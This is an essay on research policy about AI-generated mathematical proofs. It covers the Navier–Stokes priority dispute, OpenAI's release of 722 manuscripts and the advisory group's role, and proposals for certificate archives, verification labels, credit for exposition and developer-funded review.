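Governments pay for much of the research in pure mathematics, and an official who reads about the Riemann proof might reasonably ask why the government should keep paying human mathematicians if AI systems can find theorems and proof assistants can certify them. Park, who states this objection fairly, worries less about the machines than about administrators who conclude that human understanding no longer needs funding.

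Buzzard received a grant of £1 million over five years to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and the agents did it in eleven days. A funder who wanted only a certificate would have done better to wait. But The Next Web reports that the grant also committed Buzzard to adding foundational number theory to Mathlib and producing a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will produce one. The case suggests that funders should pay less for certificates and more for explanations, without necessarily paying mathematicians less.

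Park's main argument is that a country could not quickly replace lost mathematical expertise. He estimates that training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years and stresses that students learn largely by working with people who already have the skills. He expects universities to cut mathematics gradually, by freezing a post one year and dropping an advanced course the next. Some have gone further. In September 2023, before AI could prove anything of note, West Virginia University voted to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics to close a budget deficit.

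Suppose a country closed all its doctoral programmes when its youngest expert was 33, then reopened them 20 years later. The first new experts would finish 30 to 35 years after the closure, when the youngest of the original experts was between 63 and 68. A slightly longer delay would leave nobody to teach them. The country could recruit from abroad, but only if other countries had kept their own programmes open.

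This is a strong argument for keeping a core of experts as insurance, because the cost is modest and the loss would be slow to reverse, but it is a weaker argument for any particular number of them. Park also judges a country's scientific strength by the seminar titles at its best mathematics department, on the grounds that nobody has a practical motive to fake them. The titles may be a good indicator, but they don't show that the seminars help produce good engineers, because rich countries with good engineers can also afford seminars on abstruse geometry.

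Collas regards human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. He points out that funders pay for theorems through grants and publication counts but pay nobody directly for understanding. He thinks AI companies make this imbalance worse because they train their models on mathematics that people spent centuries explaining and teaching. Reading this material doesn't use it up, but it will stop growing if nobody pays the people who produce it. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction.

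He adds that AI companies reportedly got disappointing results from training on published papers and online forums, so they commissioned new material from mathematicians. If this is true, it supports his claim that good explanations are scarce and valuable, and weakens the claim that nobody will pay for them. But the companies will presumably pay only for explanations that improve their models, and they have no obvious reason to pay for a seminar or a graduate student's education.

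Collas also cites a study that credits the mathematical sciences with £495 billion of economic value and 4.2 million jobs in the United Kingdom in 2023. He says that such figures measure activity that mathematics makes possible and leave out the value of understanding. The figures are a weak argument for funding people to study the Riemann proof, because most of those jobs depend on mathematics that has been in textbooks for decades.

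Klainerman wants to protect mathematical training because he expects people to remain the main source of new concepts. His case would be much weaker if AI systems began to invent good concepts. Hadari and Koberda, by contrast, accept that mathematics may no longer depend on human work, and they ask whether writing papers without AI is still a good use of resources. They would still have each generation preserve human mathematical traditions for the next. No advance in AI could refute this argument, but mathematics would then have to compete for money with orchestras, museums and everything else that people preserve because it is worth having, and it might receive much less than it does now.

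The insurance argument and the stewardship argument both favour paying people to learn difficult mathematics thoroughly, even if they never prove anything new. Park proposes that mathematical institutes do this through "comprehension residencies", which are funded positions for reconstructing and simplifying major machine-produced proofs. The institutes would expect residents to produce an explanation instead of a publication.

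## Who should review, publish, credit and pay

A comprehension resident would spend years on a proof that somebody had already picked out as correct and important. Mathematicians mostly do that selection work unpaid. The AI systems in the First Proof test may have solved eight of the ten lemmas between them, but they also produced thousands of pages of garbage. At ten pages an hour, reading 2,000 of those pages would take 200 hours, or 25 hours for each lemma solved.

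Mathlib's reviewers face a similar problem. They have a queue of about 3,000 open submissions, and AI systems can add to it much faster than people can clear it. In *sloplib*, a discussion among Lean users that began in February, Buzzard (2026) asked what would go wrong if AI agents wrote and maintained a separate library with lower standards. Most of Mathlib's maintainers seemed to him "kind of horrified" at the idea of letting AI write Mathlib itself.

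One reason is the length of AI-written code. Joseph Myers suspected that it is ten times too long at each of several levels, with overlong proofs, unnecessary lemmas, and near-copies of whole sections. These factors multiply, so three such levels would make the code 1,000 times as long as necessary. Definitions also take time to review. Chris Henson, who mostly reads computer science, said he puts significant effort into checking any definition he knows AI helped to write. Buzzard thought checking the important definitions would not take long.

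AI could also review code. Myers suggested giving AI systems detailed instructions for the mechanical parts of a Mathlib review, which would leave maintainers more time for the rest. Another participant proposed reviews by AI alone, but only as an experiment for the separate library. Maintainers have good reason to be cautious, because an AI reviewer may miss the bad definitions that an AI author writes.

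### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on singularities in fluids for almost a year when they made a breakthrough on August 15, 2026. They had used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On September 8, the same day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, they posted their results on several related equations.

Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing rumours. In OpenAI's account, the company heard on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved and set its agents to work on all the open ones. After finishing its proof, it proposed a joint announcement to the two men, then learned that they had solved a different problem, about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI recognises that they solved that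 problem first.

Buckmaster gave his account in a public statement. He had asked OpenAI when it sent its first prompt, and for some time he got no direct answer. OpenAI eventually agreed that the first prompt came after news of his work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. According to NPR, the company has since denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. Buckmaster describes his evidence as circumstantial.

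They also disagree about an offer of authorship. Buckmaster says OpenAI would have made him an author of its paper if he had dropped Alpöge, who works for its competitor Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster accused the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck of pressing him to drop Alpöge. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

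Outsiders can't settle whether the model was trained on the sessions, because only OpenAI knows what data it used. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that training began on August 28, almost two weeks after the pair's breakthrough, so the sessions could have been included. This is only weak evidence for Buckmaster's suspicion, since the company could also have excluded them. An independent auditor with access to the training records could probably find out. Without one, a mathematician who drafts a proof with a company's AI system has to take the company's word.

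The two sides also differed in how much other people could check at first. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted Lean code with their papers. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that OpenAI had described its result to reporters before publishing the proof.

On September 11, Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a protest against AI companies using open problems to measure how good their models are. NPR counts 25 medalists, while El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* counts 27. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports more than 8,000 signatures from mathematicians around the world, and a complaint that OpenAI's haste had left no time to write the result up properly or cite earlier work.

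### The advisory group and the limits of its role

OpenAI responded by asking several mathematicians to set up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced the group on September 21. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it, and its nine members include Ulrike Tillmann and three Fields medallists, Edward Witten, Martin Hairer and Timothy Gowers.

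According to AGMAI, its members accept no payment for the work and will offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. They have no power over what a company does. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) adds that they have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality terms. Hairer also warns that it would be very naive to expect AI companies not to bend the group's words to suit their public relations.

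OpenAI stipulated that the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new mathematical results internally. But when the group published its recommendations on September 29, it began by saying that it did not endorse companies testing closed models, which outsiders cannot use, on advanced mathematical problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. The group's reason was that such testing could create a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

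A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and said it had drawn on the group's advice. The table compares the main recommendations with what the company did, based on reports by ČT24 and International Business Times (*OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing closed models on advanced problems | Published the results of such a test |
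| Use established academic channels where possible | Used a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, and said it was considering options hosted by the community |
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Publish the prompts and the model's reasoning | Summarised the reasoning for ten results, but did not publish the prompts |
| Disclose the computing costs | Gave estimates |

Part of the main prompt did become public, as thezvi quotes a line from it in *New Math from OpenAI*. The group had also asked companies not to treat mathematical results as marketing, but outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI complied.

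OpenAI followed the advice that required little sacrifice and ignored the advice that would have restricted its research. The group could not prevent this. Its main demand would also have made mathematicians wait longer for some remarkable results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich says in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that a person who proved it would have won "an instant Fields Medal".

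### What readers found in the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, sorting the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to about 9 percent of the problems, though the model may have solved others that the company thought too minor to include. An average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. thezvi reports that nearly all the results came from a single prompt to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

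Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes him as saying that this is how open science works. The list would show where the model is weak and save other people from repeating its failures. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, since they were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the number of problems solved is less impressive, because a model might choose questions that suit its methods.

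About 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to the repository's own figures. Buzzard found that some of the code proves a different theorem from the paper's main one, so the useful share is lower. OpenAI had set itself a higher standard two months earlier with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every result came with a Lean certificate and people had worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This would have meant little more than a delay for OpenAI.

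On October 7, one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found these problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4 percent of the original 722, but the real proportion of faulty manuscripts is probably higher, since hardly anyone had had time to read them.

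By the end of November, individual readers had reported on the manuscripts closest to their own interests. Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory and thought only seven were relevant, and just one of those had a formal proof. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts.

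Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), by the mathematician Melissa Lee, describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper about one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

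Lee also asked OpenAI's own model GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence that the result is wrong. If one model writes a proof and an AI reviewer rejects it, an editor still needs a proof assistant's kernel or an expert to decide whether the proof is correct.

Some mathematicians were delighted, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. But the Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said. Its members already pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or to publish AI-generated mathematical writing. A boycott might put pressure on OpenAI, but the manuscripts are already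 public. If the experts who could find mistakes refused to read the manuscripts, other people would be more likely to rely on a false result.

The advisory group called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding. The group had asked companies to publish results promptly, which may have made that process harder to manage. Some people at earlier meetings recalled OpenAI indicating that it would not release everything at once, though a spokesperson said the company was "not aware" of any such promise. Spreading the manuscripts over a year would have given referees time to keep up, but other mathematicians might have spent that year on problems that OpenAI had already solved.

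### Rules written for human authors

The most ambitious set of rules, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, appeared on June 2, 2026, before the Navier–Stokes dispute. More than 150 professors backed it. The declaration is based on values its signatories want to preserve, such as attributing results to specific authors and using proof to provide both certainty and an understanding of why a result is true.

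The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* summarises the Declaration's recommendation that researchers disclose their use of AI tools and take responsibility for the correctness of their results. The Declaration also warns governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the Declaration criticises companies for releasing results "on market timelines" instead of at the pace of human review. Ulrike Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, endorsed the Declaration before joining the advisory group.

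profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. Attempts to keep a culture unchanged through a large technological shift usually fail, he argues, so mathematicians should develop new forms of credit and new standards for publication and tenure. This is a fair criticism of the document as a long-term plan. But disclosure and responsibility would still be useful rules under almost any new system of credit.

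Most journals refuse to list an AI system as an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. The preprint server arXiv, where most mathematicians post their work before publication, also refuses and holds the human authors responsible for everything in a paper. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write. The International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics have also issued guidance.

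These rules assume that the person who takes responsibility for a proof has understood it. Alpöge disclosed Claude's role in the Riemann proof and took responsibility for announcing it. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He could vouch for the proof only because Lean had accepted it. Under the existing rules, an editor can publish or reject the result depending on whether they think this is enough. Journals would treat authors more fairly if they stated whether a human author must be able to explain the proof.

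The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules are stricter. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a solution must meet three conditions before the institute considers a prize:

1. It has appeared in a qualifying publication.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. The mathematical community generally accepts it.

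Two days after the announcement, the institute had not accepted the Navier–Stokes proof, and its rules did not yet allow it to. Even if the two-year waiting period had started on the day of the announcement, the institute could not consider a prize before September 2028. OpenAI has said it will not claim the money, so it has one less reason to publish its paper in a journal.

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the institute still listed the problem as unsolved. A four-page note and a code archive on a personal website are unlikely to count as a qualifying publication, so somebody will probably have to write a paper before the two-year period can begin.

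The institute will also have to decide what "generally accepted" means for a proof that people believe without understanding. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* quotes James Maynard as "98 or 99 percent certain" that the Riemann proof was right. He said this soon after its release, before he could have read much of it. If belief is enough, the third condition may already be nearly met. If the institute wants specialists to be able to explain the argument, the prize would reward explanation as well as proof. Either way, the waiting period gives people time to find new faults in the checkers and to start writing an explanation of the proof.

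### Four proposals and who would pay for them

Most of the suggestions from mathematicians and institutions for handling machine-made proofs fall under four proposals. These are compatible, but they put the burden on different people.

| Proposal | Main cost | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| A public archive of certificates, rechecked as software changes | Computing, and repairs to old proofs | An institute or a group of libraries |
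| Separate labels for "checked", "statement reviewed" and "explained" | Experts' time | Journals and volunteer reviewers |
| Credit and posts for exposition | Salaries, and time spent judging the work | Universities and public funders |
| A duty on AI developers to fund review | Reviewers' fees | AI companies and, indirectly, their customers |

### An archive of certificates

A public archive would keep certificates available if a company closed or lost interest. It would run new checkers on them and warn users if a certificate failed. Kim Morrison said in the *sloplib* discussion that two members of the Lean community had considered a repository called "merely-true" in late 2025, but they never launched it.

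Rechecking the proofs would be cheap. One build of the Fermat proof takes about 576 core-hours, which would cost about $29 at a typical cloud price of around five cents per core-hour. An archive could rebuild 1,000 such proofs every month for about $350,000 a year.

Repairs could cost much more, since the Fermat proof needed thousands of them. The archive could avoid most repairs by storing each proof in the plain format that separate checkers read, along with the version of Lean that produced it. Users could then recheck an old proof, but they might not be able to build on it with the current version of Lean. AI agents could make the repairs needed for that, at a price that would depend on how much the agents improve.

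Several Lean users worried that such a collection might harm Mathlib. Chris Birkbeck thought people might stop contributing to Mathlib if a poor version of the same theory already existed elsewhere. Anyone who cleaned up the poor version might also get little recognition, because an AI system had "already done" the theorem. Bryan Wang pointed out that an unchecked library could become too large for an ordinary mathematician's computer. Others feared that AI systems trained on so much badly organised code would learn to write more of it.

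These objections are stronger against a library that people build on than against an archive. A library needs one good definition of each object, but an archive can store proofs that use incompatible definitions. The archive should therefore discourage people from importing its contents, and Mathlib should remain the place for definitions that people want to reuse. Wang also predicted that AI companies would keep private libraries, especially when they could win a big prize. An archive can't force them to publish, but journals could refuse to consider a computer-checked theorem until its certificate was in the archive.

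### Separate labels

OpenAI described its October manuscripts as results at different stages of verification. Readers could use that information more easily if every archive and journal labelled the stages in the same way:

- "Checked" would mean that named versions of at least two separate checkers had accepted the proof.
- "Statement reviewed" would mean that a named expert had read the formal statement and its definitions and confirmed that they match the theorem in the paper.
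- "Explained" would mean that people who had no part in producing the proof could follow and discuss an account of its main ideas.

Wiles's theorem would have all three labels. The Riemann Hypothesis would have the first two, and most of the October manuscripts would have none. A manuscript without Lean code could still receive the third label, or pass ordinary refereeing, but readers would know that no kernel had checked it.

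Each label takes much more effort than the one before. A machine can do the first check overnight. Reviewing a statement may take an expert from a minute to several weeks. Leonardo de Moura told a symposium in May that this review is "still going to be a human activity", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). Explaining a hard proof can take months, even when it comes with a prose version.

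Labels can give false confidence. The false Collatz disproof would have been wrongly labeled "checked", so an archive would have to record the versions and withdraw the label when somebody found a relevant bug. A company could also advertise a hundred "checked" theorems and hope the public didn't notice that the other labels were missing. This already happens with the word "verified", but having three labels would at least make the omission easier for a journalist to spot.

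"Explained" is the hardest label to award. A journal could apply Terence Tao's test by publishing a recording of a talk and the questions after it, so that readers could judge the answers themselves. But experts will disagree about borderline cases, and a label awarded too early could discourage others from looking for a better explanation. Linking to the best available exposition would do less harm than awarding a permanent label.

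### Credit and posts for exposition

The Stanford Daily also reports that Tao described an "incentive gap" between producing a proof and digesting it. Universities could narrow this gap by hiring and promoting people for good explanations. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an October meeting where 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommended something similar. They said academic incentives must change as the relative value of different types of work changes. They also wanted publication formats to make room for exposition and databases, and asked departments to start with the changes to hiring and review they could make immediately.

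Departments can give more credit for exposition without a new budget, but each post they give to an expositor leaves one fewer for other candidates. The summit's report acknowledges that the changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. Hiring committees can count theorems or rely on a journal's reputation, but they would have to read an explanation to judge it.

Paying for new posts would be expensive. If one person spent a year on each of the 372 families in the October release, at $100,000 a year per person, the total would be about $37 million. Most of the results don't deserve a year's work, so funders would have to choose a few and would miss some good ones.

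A more serious objection is that AI systems may soon write most of the explanations. A university that had appointed people to write them would then have paid for text that anyone could get in an afternoon. But those people would also understand the mathematics, and the earlier arguments for funding expertise were about that understanding. Bubeck, who works for a company that could gain from automating explanation, made the same distinction at Stanford: "You have to do the understanding for yourself." Committees should therefore give more weight to how well candidates answer questions than to the polish of their written expositions.

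### Making developers pay for review

AI companies decide how many proofs to release, but other people do most of the work of reading them. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on its October results but hasn't given dates. A duty to fund review would make such payments predictable and would also apply to companies that are less willing to pay.

Paying referees would cost little for a large AI company. If each of the 722 manuscripts took a referee 40 hours, the total would be 28,880 hours, or about 14 working years. At $100 an hour, the reviews would cost about $2.9 million. NPR estimates that the computation for the Navier–Stokes proof alone would have cost between $6 million and $10 million at OpenAI's published prices. Badly written papers may well take longer to review, but even at 120 hours per manuscript, the reviews would cost about as much as that one computation.

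Money would not produce more experts, though. Only a few people may be able to referee a given manuscript, and refereeing it takes time from their own research or students. A large fee could make this worse by drawing the best specialists into reviewing whatever AI companies choose to publish. Reviewers would need the right to refuse, and a company that released more than they could review would have to wait.

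Payment could also make reviewers less willing to criticise. The advisory group avoids this problem by accepting no money, but nine unpaid people cannot referee hundreds of papers. It would be better if companies paid into a fund controlled by a mathematical society, which would choose the reviewers and publish their reports, including the unfavourable ones.

The fund could charge less for a result that came with a checked proof of a statement experts had already reviewed, because it would take much less time to assess. OpenAI would then have had a financial reason to formalize more of its October manuscripts before releasing them. But a fee for every release might also lead companies to keep their results secret, which would be worse for mathematicians than having them released in an untidy repository. Charging only when a company publicly claims to have solved a problem would be safer,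 since that is when other people feel obliged to check.

No mathematical society can force a company to pay. Journals could require payment before considering a paper, but OpenAI has shown that a company can get worldwide attention without a journal. A government could require payment by law, though it would have to define an AI-generated proof and exempt a student who pays $20 a month for a chatbot. It would also have to decide who pays when an employee publishes independently. For example, Alpöge worked on fluids in a personal capacity, using tools from both his employer and its main competitor.
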